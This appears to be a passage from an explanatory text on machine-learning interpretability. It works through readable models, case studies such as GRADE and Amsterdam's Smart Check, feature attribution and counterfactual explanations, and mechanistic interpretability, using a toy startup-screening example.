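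Neither a points system nor an additive model with one curve per input can reproduce the toy screener. An applicant with nothing but growth gets an interview only with long answers, so long answers would have to raise the score. An applicant with nothing but a prior startup gets one only with short answers, so long answers would have to lower it. A designer can get round this by allowing terms that depend on two inputs at once:

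score = r − r × l + g × l

This gives 1 to the four kinds of applicant who get interviews and 0 to the others, but makes the model a little harder to read. A designer who insisted on one curve per input might instead end up with the toy screener's rival, a points system in which growth and a prior startup each earn one point and anyone with at least one point gets an interview. Choosing a readable form can therefore change who gets an interview.

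### Rudin's argument

Rudin, a computer scientist, argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use models like these instead of opaque models with explanations attached. Her first premise is that such explanations are unreliable. The explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the opaque one. If the imitation were perfect, it could replace the original, as the two-line list replaces the toy network. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong about what the original does in one case in ten, and the person reading it does not know which. Even when the two models agree, they may rely on different inputs.

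The second premise is that readable models are often just as accurate. Rudin limits this claim to structured data, that is, tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests. The three-rule list above has error rates similar to COMPAS's, which uses more than 130 factors. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped researchers find and correct mistakes in the data, which improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did.

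Beating COMPAS does not show that a short list can match the best opaque model, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and it is not a machine learning model. Rudin adds, however, that standard and readable learning methods predict reoffending about equally well. The pneumonia project is a counterexample for the simplest models, since its neural networks clearly beat logistic regression. But Marx and colleagues found many models with nearly equal accuracy for the same kind of reoffending records, which makes the premise more plausible. If many rules fit a dataset equally well, a short one may well be among them.

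Rudin's third premise is that opacity causes problems of its own when the stakes are high. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current charge is, so judges have to account for that themselves, and some may not know they need to. A visible formula would show them. Long forms also lead to mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of answers, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error. But this last problem comes from the number of inputs, so a readable model with 130 inputs would share it.

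From these premises Rudin derives a possible legal rule that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy an opaque model if a readable one performs as well. A weaker version would only require those who introduce opaque models to report how accurate readable ones are. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the strong version so that the deployer must prove that no readable model of similar accuracy exists, and predicts that opaque models would then rarely, if ever, qualify. That seems right, but partly for a bad reason, since failing to find such a model does not prove that none exists. Rudin grants that readable models can take more expertise and much harder computation to build. The weaker rule requires a comparison that any competent company could carry out, and it would expose most of the cases Rudin worries about.

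A readable rule is also easier to exploit. If Y Combinator published the toy screener's two lines, first-time founders with growing companies would write long answers. Rudin replies that a system people can game was probably measuring the wrong thing. This reply works well for answer length but less well for prior startups, because experience may be a sensible thing to look for and still be easy to exaggerate.

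The accuracy premise fails most clearly when a single input means nothing on its own, such as the brightness of one pixel in an image or the air pressure at one instant in a recording. A curve showing how the score depends on the 5,000th pixel would be useless, because that pixel may show a face in one photograph and a wall in the next. Rudin accepts that deep networks brought large gains in computer vision, though she thinks designers can build some kinds of readability into them. Startup applications consist largely of free text, which has a similar problem because what a word contributes depends on the words around it.

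### Choosing graduate students

The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used a readable model for a task much like Y Combinator's. *GRADE* (Waters and Miikkulainen, 2013) describes a system that predicted whether the admissions committee would accept each applicant to the PhD programme. Waters and Miikkulainen trained it on 1,467 applications from the previous four years. The system used logistic regression to estimate each applicant's probability of admission. A penalty on the size of the weights pushed most of them to exactly zero, leaving 58 of the 427 features with nonzero weights.

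Waters and Miikkulainen also tried small neural networks, which did worse because they fitted the training records too closely. Support vector machines, another standard method, did nearly as well as logistic regression but used almost every feature. Choosing the readable model did not reduce accuracy on this task, although 1,467 records are few enough to favour simple models.

GRADE turned each probability into a score out of five and listed the applicant's two strongest and two weakest attributes. In 2013, it sorted 588 applications into 27 likely admissions, 148 possible ones and 413 likely rejections. Only the middle group needed a full review, which took about 20 minutes. For the others, a reviewer spent around four minutes checking the score and did a full review only if the score seemed wrong. Waters and Miikkulainen estimate that this cut the committee's work from 549 hours to 145.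 GRADE matched the final decision 87.1% of the time, only slightly more often than rejecting everyone would have (84.4%). It was much better at identifying applicants who had no chance than at choosing among the rest.

Anyone in the department could look at GRADE's weights. High undergraduate grades raised an applicant's predicted chance of admission, as did attending a college whose earlier applicants had often been admitted. A good score on the verbal test mattered only for applicants who also did well on the quantitative test. The weights for the letters of recommendation were harder to interpret, because GRADE compressed the words of each applicant's letters into 50 numbers, none with an obvious meaning. Waters and Miikkulainen had to run experiments to find out which words affected the predictions. Words such as "best" and "research" predicted admission, while "good" and "programming"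 predicted rejection. The personal statements did not improve the predictions, and GRADE did not use them.

When Waters and Miikkulainen gave the model each applicant's gender, ethnicity and national origin, it assigned all three a weight of zero. They took this as evidence that the committee had decided on academic merit, but the evidence is weak because the penalty tends to remove any feature whose information is already present in others. Critics quoted by Inside Higher Ed pointed out that the model might undervalue women's colleges and historically Black universities, and that recommenders describe women and men differently. Using a college's past admission rate would also perpetuate any prejudice the committee had against its students. Manish Raghavan, who studies bias in algorithms, was surprised that nobody seemed to have compared GRADE's scores across demographic groups.

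The department stopped using GRADE in early 2020, after seven years. When graduate students criticised the system publicly that winter, the department tweeted that it had phased GRADE out because such systems can encode bias, according to the AI Incident Database. A university statement to the news programme Texas Standard said instead that changes in the data and software had made the system hard to maintain. It also said that GRADE never decided who got in, since at least one faculty member evaluated each applicant at every stage. But a four-minute check by someone who has already seen a low score provides little independent judgment.

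### Choosing founders

A more recent test comes closer still to Altman's problem. Ihlamur (2026), in *When Career Data Runs Out*, tried to predict which founders would succeed, using a public benchmark of 4,500 anonymised career histories, of which 9% belong to successes. The benchmark's measure combines two quantities. Precision, P, is the share of a model's picks that succeed, and recall, R, is the share of all successes that it picks. The measure, called F0.5, is

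F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

It runs from 0 to 1 and gives precision more weight than recall, on the assumption that backing too many bad companies hurts an investor more than missing good ones.

Ihlamur held back 900 founders for validation. The rule "pick anyone who has previously sold a company or taken one public" scored 0.289. The best model built from the career records alone scored 0.303, with a precision of 0.333 and a recall of 0.222. A language model that predicted directly from a summary of each career scored 0.127.

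The gap between 0.289 and 0.303 is easier to judge as numbers of founders. Of the 900 founders, 81 succeeded. The reported figures imply that the rule picked 36 founders, of whom 13 succeeded, and that the model picked 54, of whom 18 succeeded. The model applied the same rule first, so it added 18 picks and five successes.

The validation result probably overstates the rule's performance, though. Among the 3,600 founders used for training, the rule picked 106, of whom about 26 succeeded, for an F0.5 of only 0.17. The full model averaged 0.25 when Ihlamur tested it on several splits of the data. Its lead over the rule may therefore be larger than the headline figures indicate.

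The model is fairly readable. It adds up 227 tiny decision trees, each of which uses a single feature, so the trees for each feature add up to one curve. The result is an additive model with at most 28 curves, a few of them for features that combine two facts. Ihlamur also tried random forests, deeper trees and mixtures of models, but none did better, perhaps because 405 successes are too few to support a more complicated model.

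So far this supports Rudin, but the benchmark's leaderboard does not. Ihlamur's model scored 0.281 on the organisers' private set of founders. The top entry, a language model trained by trial and error on the same task, scored 0.366. The second-place method, which scored 0.340, has a language model write an investment policy in ordinary English and keep revising it. A person can read the policy, but not the network that applies it. On this benchmark, the readable model is somewhat less accurate even though the data are structured.

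All of these scores are low. Ihlamur's model identified 73 of the 405 successful founders in the private set and wrongly predicted success for 151 who failed. In the validation set, 84% of the successful founders had never sold a company or taken one public, and almost nothing in their records distinguished them from the failures. Ihlamur suggests that better predictions would need information about the idea, the team or the market. An investor would find much of that in the written answers, but a short list of rules cannot use those answers until a person or another model has extracted facts from them.

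### A language model with named concepts

Designers could try to make the language model itself readable. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, attempted this at a company called Guide Labs with Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. They call a model inherently interpretable, for a given kind of explanation, if its training ensures five things:

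- *Nativeness.* The variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
- *Agreement.* The explanation predicts, within a stated tolerance, how the output will change if someone alters those variables.
- *Validity.* The alterations are of a kind the model met in training, so its response to them means something.
- *Interpretation.* The description that people see for each variable is accurate.
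- *Coverage.* The variables account for at least a stated share of the output, and the explanation reports the remainder.

To meet these conditions, Madsen and colleagues forced every prediction through a layer of concepts. They first built a library of over 33,000 concepts, from broad themes to particular techniques, and labelled the training text with them. Just before Steerling produces a word, it expresses its internal state as a sum of concepts, each with its own strength. The score for any candidate word is then

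score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Suppose that, for the word "yes", a concept for company growth contributes 1.2, other named concepts 0.5, unnamed ones 0.4 and the remainder −0.1, giving a score of 2.0. Removing the growth concept would lower the score to exactly 0.8, which a reader can calculate without running the model again. As in the additive model, the score is a sum of contributions, but here they come from concepts instead of inputs.

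Steerling was trained on about 1.35 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of making the model readable, because less computing power would lower the score anyway. Madsen and colleagues therefore also trained smaller models with and without the concept layer. They conclude that the layer reduces performance by a small amount that does not grow with scale, though the margins of error on their fitted curves are wide.

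During the main training run, the model's scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from their peak. Madsen and colleagues attribute the drop to the way they hid words from the model. Near the end of the run, adjusting the concepts did not reliably change what the model wrote. The researchers then trained it further on a mixture with more code and mathematics.

The guarantees are narrower than the word "interpretable" suggests, and Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that people can understand the entire model. About 88% of the weight behind Steerling's predictions passes through the concept layer, but people can read only part of that share because it includes unnamed concepts, which the model learns on its own and which outnumber the named ones by three to one. Not all the names are clear, either. Nine people rated lists of the words most typical of 100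 sampled concepts, and judged 55% of the lists they rated to form a recognisable concept and 17% to be incoherent.

A concept can also encode more than its name suggests. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The reported contribution to the output would be accurate, but the label would be misleading. In a screener, "leadership" could hide a preference for men in the same way. The layers that compute how strongly each concept applies are also an ordinary opaque network, so an investor might learn that "leadership" raised a founder's score by 0.7 without learning what in the application had counted as leadership.

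### A readable model in Amsterdam

Amsterdam's welfare department took unusual care in building a readable model, Smart Check, but it still treated people unequally. Smart Check was meant to select benefit applications for closer review by investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. It was an explainable boosting machine, an additive model whose curves are built from many small decision trees, and it used 15 features, including an applicant's assets and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

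The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations and tested it on real applications before it affected anyone. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch citizenship and 13.7% of those with it. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. The city then retrained the model, giving some past cases more weight and others less, until most of this difference disappeared.

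In 2023, Amsterdam piloted Smart Check on nearly 1,600 live welfare applications. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the model flagged more people than caseworkers did, although it was meant to flag fewer, and was no better at finding applications that warranted investigation. Its bias had also changed direction, and it was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. That November Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge, stopped the project, later explaining that so much bias would have been very hard to justify. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants.

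The city and the journalists found these biases by counting errors in each group, which they could have done just as well with an opaque model. Reading the curves could not have revealed them. The curve for registered addresses shows how much each extra address adds to the risk score, but not which groups of people tend to have several addresses, or how many of those people had filled in their forms correctly.

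Making a model readable also doesn't settle what counts as fair. In the first test, the model wrongly flagged a larger share of non-Dutch applicants than of Dutch ones. But among the people it flagged, 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the others were flagged wrongly, so the Dutch fared worse by that measure. Amsterdam chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and Lighthouse Reports found that correcting the model by that measure made it worse by the second.

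Readability did have some use. The city could publish the list of features, and reporters with copies of the model could work out how it would score an imaginary applicant. The model probably performed poorly in part because its threshold was too low, since more than half of the cases in the training data deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of applicants. Nobody has explained why the bias reversed.

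The Dutch Algorithm Register's page on Smart Check, *Researchworthiness*, was last changed in September 2025 and lists the model as out of use. It still describes the model as transparent and explainable, and as better than a staff member at judging which applications to investigate.

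## Explaining an opaque model from its inputs and outputs

A deployer that finds no readable model accurate enough can keep an opaque one and explain its decisions afterwards. Most methods for doing this run the model on altered inputs and compare the outputs, so they need little or no knowledge of its internals. Three common methods answer different questions:

- *Feature attribution*: how much did each fact about this applicant contribute to the score?
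- *Counterfactual explanation*: what change would have altered this decision?
- *Paired-input testing*: across many applicants, does changing one fact change the decision?

### Dividing a score among the inputs

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) used his method in SHAP, now a very popular tool for dividing a model's prediction among its inputs. The calculation starts from a comparison applicant, called the baseline. It switches the facts one at a time from the baseline's values to the real applicant's and records how much each switch changes the score. Because these effects depend on the order of the switches, the calculation averages them over every possible order.

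A growing company whose experienced founder writes long answers has *g*, *r* and *l* all equal to 1, and it scores 2 on the toy screener. The baseline applicant has 0 for every input and scores 0.

| Order of switches | Growth adds | Prior startup adds | Long answers add |
|---|---|---|---|
| g, r, l | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| g, l, r | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| r, g, l | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| r, l, g | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| l, g, r | 2 | 0 | 0 |
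| l, r, g | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The prior startup gets a quarter of the credit, but without it the score would still be 2. Its share comes only from the orders where it precedes the long answers, while the screener still responds to experience. The share reflects the fact that the prior startup would have secured an interview if this founder had written short answers. But the founder would be wrong to conclude from it that experience raised this particular score.

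With more features, a formula is easier than a list of orders. The share of feature *i* is the sum, over every set S of other features, of

|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

Here n is the number of features, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before *i*. For the prior startup, the empty set contributes 2/6 × 1, the set containing only growth contributes 1/6 × 1, and the other two sets contribute nothing, so the total is 0.5.

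According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), only Shapley values satisfy four conditions. The features' shares add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. Features that contribute equally get equal shares, and a feature that never makes a difference gets nothing. If a model is the sum of two others, its shares are the sums of theirs. These conditions do not determine which baseline to use, and the table shows how the same applicant's shares change with that choice.

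| Baseline | Baseline score | Growth | Prior startup | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Long answers only | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Growth only | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Average of all eight kinds | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

Depending on the baseline company, growth can get all the credit or none of it, even when the screener and the applicant stay the same. If the baseline company is also growing, growth cannot explain why its score differs from the applicant's. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution method relies on such assumptions, and ask researchers to report them with their results.

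The shares also depend on which output the method explains. The formula r − r × l + g × l makes the same decisions as the toy network but scores everyone 0 or 1. Applied to this formula with the all-zero baseline, the method gives growth and the prior startup 0.5 each and long answers 0. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that SHAP attributions can also differ between types of trained model that make the same predictions.

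Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It fits a simple model to the opaque model's behaviour near a single case. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes how LIME samples inputs similar to that case, runs the opaque model on them and fits a weighted sum to the outputs. LIME treats the features with the largest weights as the most important.

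The weights also depend on which applicants count as similar. If the sample consists of the applicant with *g* = *r* = *l* = 1 and the three kinds that differ from it in one fact, the sum 2g + l − 1 gives all four scores exactly, so the prior startup gets no weight. Fitting all eight kinds equally gives g + 0.5r + 0.5l − 0.25, where the prior startup has a weight of 0.5.

### Checking attributions against the model

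For images, an attribution is usually a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the maps. The maps from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, barely changed. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that picks out outlines without any training, which may be why they looked convincing.

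Plain gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, passed the test, as did GradCAM. Results were mixed for Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one. The outline of a bird stayed visible in its maps after the researchers had randomised several groups of layers, but the signs of the attributions no longer matched the originals.

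*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues in response that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the task. When images contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. Researchers still use the test to check new methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), whose maps changed considerably when the weights were randomised. Passing shows only that a map depends on the weights, so a map that passes could still highlight the wrong pixels.

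Different methods also give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered such conflicts. One described a loan refusal where a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. In a separate survey of 24 data scientists, 86% of responses either described an arbitrary rule for settling conflicts, such as choosing a favourite method, or gave no way to settle them.

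SHAP can give different explanations for the same decision each time it is run. An exact calculation for 30 features would involve about 537 million sets of the other features for each feature, so SHAP usually relies on samples. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran it repeatedly on the same models and cases. In one case, where the model confidently refused credit, the top three features were the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in one run, and savings, the checking account and credit history in another.

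On a large credit dataset, two SHAP runs on the same neural network disagreed about the most important feature 42.9% of the time. On two much smaller datasets, the usual top feature ranked first in about 96% to 97% of runs. A deployer can find out how serious the problem is for its own model by running SHAP several times instead of relying on one run.

Disagreement between explanations does not show which is right. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports a test of SHAP and LIME on a readable model, for which the researchers could calculate each feature's importance exactly. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, SHAP's agreement with the true ranking rose from 0.72 with 25 samples to 0.87 with 500. LIME's stayed near 0.63 regardless of sample size, and its top ten features included only about six of the true ten.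 LIME measures a slightly different kind of importance, which may explain some of the gap.

### What an attribution leaves open

Even without sampling error, a feature's Shapley value can be zero when changing that feature would change the score. The rejected applicant with *g* = 0 and *r* = *l* = 1 is an experienced founder who writes long answers and whose company is not growing. With the all-zero baseline, the exact Shapley values are 0.5 for the prior startup, −0.5 for long answers and 0 for growth. Growth gets 0 because the baseline company isn't growing either, but if this founder's company were growing, the score would rise from 0 to 2.

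Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that failures of this kind are widespread. Their main theorem makes three assumptions:

- *The attribution method is complete and linear.* It is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the share that its own function would get. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both.
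- *The feature varies continuously.* The baseline must also include values outside the range that the user is asking about.
- *The model could be any of a rich class of functions.* The class must include functions made by joining straight pieces, as neural networks of reasonable size can do.

Suppose someone has only the attribution and must decide whether more revenue would raise or lower an applicant's score. Let sensitivity be the chance of answering "lower" when that is right, and specificity the chance of answering "raise" when that is right, each measured on the model where the person does worst. The theorem states that

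specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip already achieves 0.5 for both, so no way of reading the attribution is guaranteed to beat guessing.

An input's share of a score does not show whether increasing that input would raise or lower the score. In an example where revenue is the only input, the baseline is a company with no revenue, which scores 3, and an applicant with $50,000 a month scores 5. Because the method is complete, meaning that the inputs' shares add up to the difference between the two scores, revenue's share must be 2. The share is 2 if the score rises steadily from 3 to 5 and keeps rising, in which case more revenue would help the applicant. It is also 2 if the score climbs to 7 at $30,000 and then falls, passing through 5 at $50,000, in which case more revenue would hurt.

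The theorem covers the worst case, and trained networks might be easier to explain, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing. All these methods do work for linear models, and gradients are reliable for very small changes to the input.

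Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, attribute misleading SHAP scores to the way SHAP defines v(S), the value it assigns to a set of inputs S. Their example is a model with two inputs, each 0 or 1. If the first input is 1, the output is always 1. If the first is 0, the output is −0.5 or 1.5, depending on the second. When both inputs are 1, the first alone guarantees the output, but with an average baseline it gets a SHAP score of 0 and the second gets 0.25.

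Their alternative sets v(S) to 1 if the features in S are enough to guarantee the decision, and to 0 otherwise. For the toy applicant with all three facts, growth plus either other fact guarantees an interview, so the shares become 2/3 for growth and 1/6 each for the prior startup and long answers. With this definition, a feature gets zero only if it is irrelevant. Checking guarantees is very hard for a complex model, so their tool can check them on a sample of cases instead. A case outside the sample might still break the guarantee.

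Correlated features cause a separate problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are correlated, no ranking of their importance can at once match the model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. If growth and hiring nearly always went together, one trained copy of a screener might rely mostly on growth and another on hiring, so a ranking that was right for one copy would be wrong for the other. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

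Averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models reduces the reversals to under 1%, but some features are then reported as tied. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) suggests giving credit to groups of features instead. Averaging suits a researcher who wants to know what generally matters in the data, but the average may not describe the particular model that an applicant faces.

### Asking what would have changed one decision

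Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one needs to know and then running the model on the relevant inputs. A rejected founder, for example, probably wants to know what would have led to an interview. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed explaining automated decisions by answering such questions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). The usual method is to search for the smallest change to the inputs that alters the decision.

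For the experienced founder with long answers and no growth, there are two such changes. "Show growth" raises the score to 2, and "write shorter answers" raises it to 1. Both explanations are true, and each requires changing only one fact. The investor decides which to give, and might well choose growth because it sounds sensible and does not reveal that the screener lowers this founder's score for long answers. The founder would probably prefer to hear about the answers, because shortening them takes an afternoon.

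Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that choosing which change to report gives decision makers a great deal of power. Even a company that honestly wanted to report the smallest change would need a common scale for features such as revenue and word counts, and the training data alone cannot supply one. A single action may also change several features. A borrower who hears that a higher income would have secured a loan might change jobs to earn more, and then be refused for having spent too little time in the new job.

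The investor could list every change that would reverse a rejection, but people could reconstruct the model from enough of these lists. For the toy screener, complete lists of single changes for the four rejected kinds of applicant would reveal the whole rule. Some companies would refuse to disclose that much, and legal duties to give reasons may not require it.

The investor also cannot avoid choosing by giving everyone the same explanation, because a first-time founder with a growing company and short answers needs to write more, while the experienced founder needs to write less. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) prove that no method can always provide an explanation, suggest only real changes to the applicant's own facts, and also give the same explanations to everyone who got the same decision. They identify five types of counterfactual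 and find that nearly all existing tools produce only one, a change enough to alter one particular decision.

### Changing one fact across many cases

A counterfactual explanation covers one applicant. To learn whether a fact matters more generally, a tester can change it for many applicants, keep everything else the same and count how often the decision changes. DeGrave and colleagues did this on a very small scale by swapping the side markers on two X-rays. Researchers have used larger tests of this kind to find biases in language models that screen job applicants.

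The toy screener's eight kinds of applicant form four pairs for each fact, and the applicants in each pair differ only in that fact. Changing growth alters the decision in two pairs, and so does changing the prior startup. Changing answer length also alters the decision in two pairs, but in opposite directions, so comparing interview rates misses the effect. A paired-input test finds it if the tester counts changes in both directions.

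To rule out random variation between runs, Arcuschin and colleagues' test for hidden biases looks for changes that mostly go one way, so it would miss the effect. A tester who suspected an effect like that of answer length could run each version several times and compare the results within each pair.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that direct testing can come with a guarantee. Suppose that the output never changes by more than L times the change in an input. A tester wants to know whether raising one feature by up to δ can move the output by at least ε. With n runs at random values in that range, the test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of at least

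1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n

For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the probability after n runs is 1 − 0.6^n, or about 92% after five runs. If ten features can change together, the test needs roughly 20,000 runs for a probability above 90%. A computer can do that easily, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so someone has to suggest which changes to try.

Attributions can help with that even if they are unreliable as final answers. In experiments from the paper that introduced LIME, people without expertise used its explanations to work out which of two text classifiers would do better in the real world. They also greatly improved a poor classifier by changing the features it used. An engineer who sees a large share attributed to a hospital's X-ray markers can follow up with a paired-input test, which can show whether the markers matter, without trusting the exact number.

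Counterfactual explanations can be just as useful to a founder if the question is narrow enough. One more run can settle whether the same application with shorter answers would have got an interview, assuming the screener gives the same output each time. But the result holds only for the current model. If the investor retrains the screener before the next deadline, a founder who has cut every answer in half may find that long answers now do better.

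## Reading a rule from the network's internals

Running a screener on altered applications reveals only the effects that someone thought to test. An investor who has the network's parameters can also examine its internal computations. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour by working out which of these computations produce it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the field's origins to the 1980s, when researchers showed that a network could represent a concept across several nodes. By 2014, others had found that the early layers of an image network detect edges and that deeper layers respond to more complex patterns.

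Looking inside the toy screener reveals its rule almost at once. The activation h1 is 1 only for growing companies with long answers, and h2 is 1 only for experienced founders with short ones. Either activation is enough for an interview, so the two descriptions together make up the rule. Many nodes in large networks seem to have no such description.

### Features and directions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this sentence is about revenue". The activations in a layer are a list of numbers, and researchers usually assume that each feature corresponds to a pattern in that list. Anthropic's work on its Claude 3 Sonnet model, quoted in *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, describes features as "directions in their activation spaces". The more strongly a feature is present, the further the activations move in its direction. Concept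 injection uses the same idea by adding a concept's direction to the activations.

Some nodes, usually called neurons, respond to more than one feature, which makes a network harder to read. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes one in an image network that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Language models seemed to have many polysemantic neurons. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for 307,000 neurons in the older model GPT-2, but only 5,203 explanations captured more than half of the variation in their neuron's activity.

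The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. Suppose that two neurons, whose activations can be negative, have to represent three facts about an applicant:

- growth: (1, 0)
- prior startup: (−0.5, 0.87)
- long answers: (−0.5, −0.87)

To detect a feature, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adds the results. An application that shows only growth produces the activations (1, 0). The total is then 1 for growth and −0.5 for each of the other two features, and if the next layer replaces negative totals with zero, only growth remains. Two neurons can therefore represent three features, but the first neuron responds to all of them.

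The arrangement works less well when features occur together. Growth and a prior startup add up to (0.5, 0.87), which gives a reading of about 0.5 for each, half its true strength. Superposition therefore suits features that rarely coincide. If a network relies on it, someone who studies one neuron at a time will see only confusing mixtures of features.

### Changing an activation and watching the output

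Activations can contain information that the network never uses. If the toy screener had a third node that was 1 for every founder named Anna but had a weight of 0 in the score, anyone could tell from the activations whether a founder was named Anna, even though the name never affected a decision.

To find out what an activation does, researchers change it, let the rest of the network run and compare the outputs. In *ablation*, they replace the activation with zero or its average value, and in *patching*, they replace it with the value it had on another input. On the toy screener, a growing company whose first-time founder writes long answers scores 2, and ablating h1 reduces this to 0. A company with an experienced founder, long answers and no growth scores 0, but copying h1 from the growing company raises its score to 2.

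A circuit is a group of components and the connections between them that together produce some behaviour. Researchers usually want to find the smallest circuit that accounts for the behaviour and to say what each part computes.

### A network that adds by means of waves

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out almost completely how one small network adds two whole numbers modulo 113, which means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained the network on about 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised those, and only much later in training began to get the others right.

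The network had learned to treat the numbers as positions on a circle, like the hours on a clock. It represents a number *a* by two waves, cos(wa) and sin(wa), where

w = 2πk / 113

and *k* is a whole number that sets how often the wave repeats. To add *a* and *b*, the network combines their waves using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

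It then gives every possible answer *c* a score, using a third:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 after any whole number of turns. For 100 + 20 and the answer 7, a + b − c is 113, which makes exactly *k* turns, so the score is 1. All wrong answers score lower.

With only one wave, the right answer might score barely higher than a wrong one. If *k* is 1, the wrong answer 8 scores 0.998, just below the right answer's 1. The network therefore adds up waves with several values of *k*, mainly 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these five waves count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer 8 scores about −2.

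Nanda and colleagues found the waves in the network's weights and activations, and confirmed their role by ablation. Removing the five main waves ruined the network's performance, but removing the rest did not hurt it. Their explanation is much shorter than a table of 12,769 answers, and it shows why the network can answer questions that were not in its training data.

This is as close as anyone has come to reading a learned rule directly from a network, but the task was unusually favourable because mathematicians already knew the identities, so the researchers could recognise them. No one knows of a similar formula for identifying promising founders, and if a screener had learned one, it might be hard to recognise.

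### Unpacking larger models

If a large model stores its features in superposition, researchers first have to separate them. The most common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the first one's recorded activations. It has a long list of possible features, usually many more than the layer has neurons. For each set of activations *x*, it gives every feature a strength *f*, which cannot be negative, and tries to rebuild *x* from the features' directions *d*:

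rebuilt x = f1 × d1 + f2 × d2 + … + fm × dm

Training minimises

squared difference between x and rebuilt x + λ × (f1 + f2 + … + fm)

where λ is a price for using features, much like the price of a rule in CORELS. It pushes most of the strengths to zero, so that only a few features remain for each input. A person or another model then names each feature by reading the texts that activate it most. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, this worked on models with billions of parameters.

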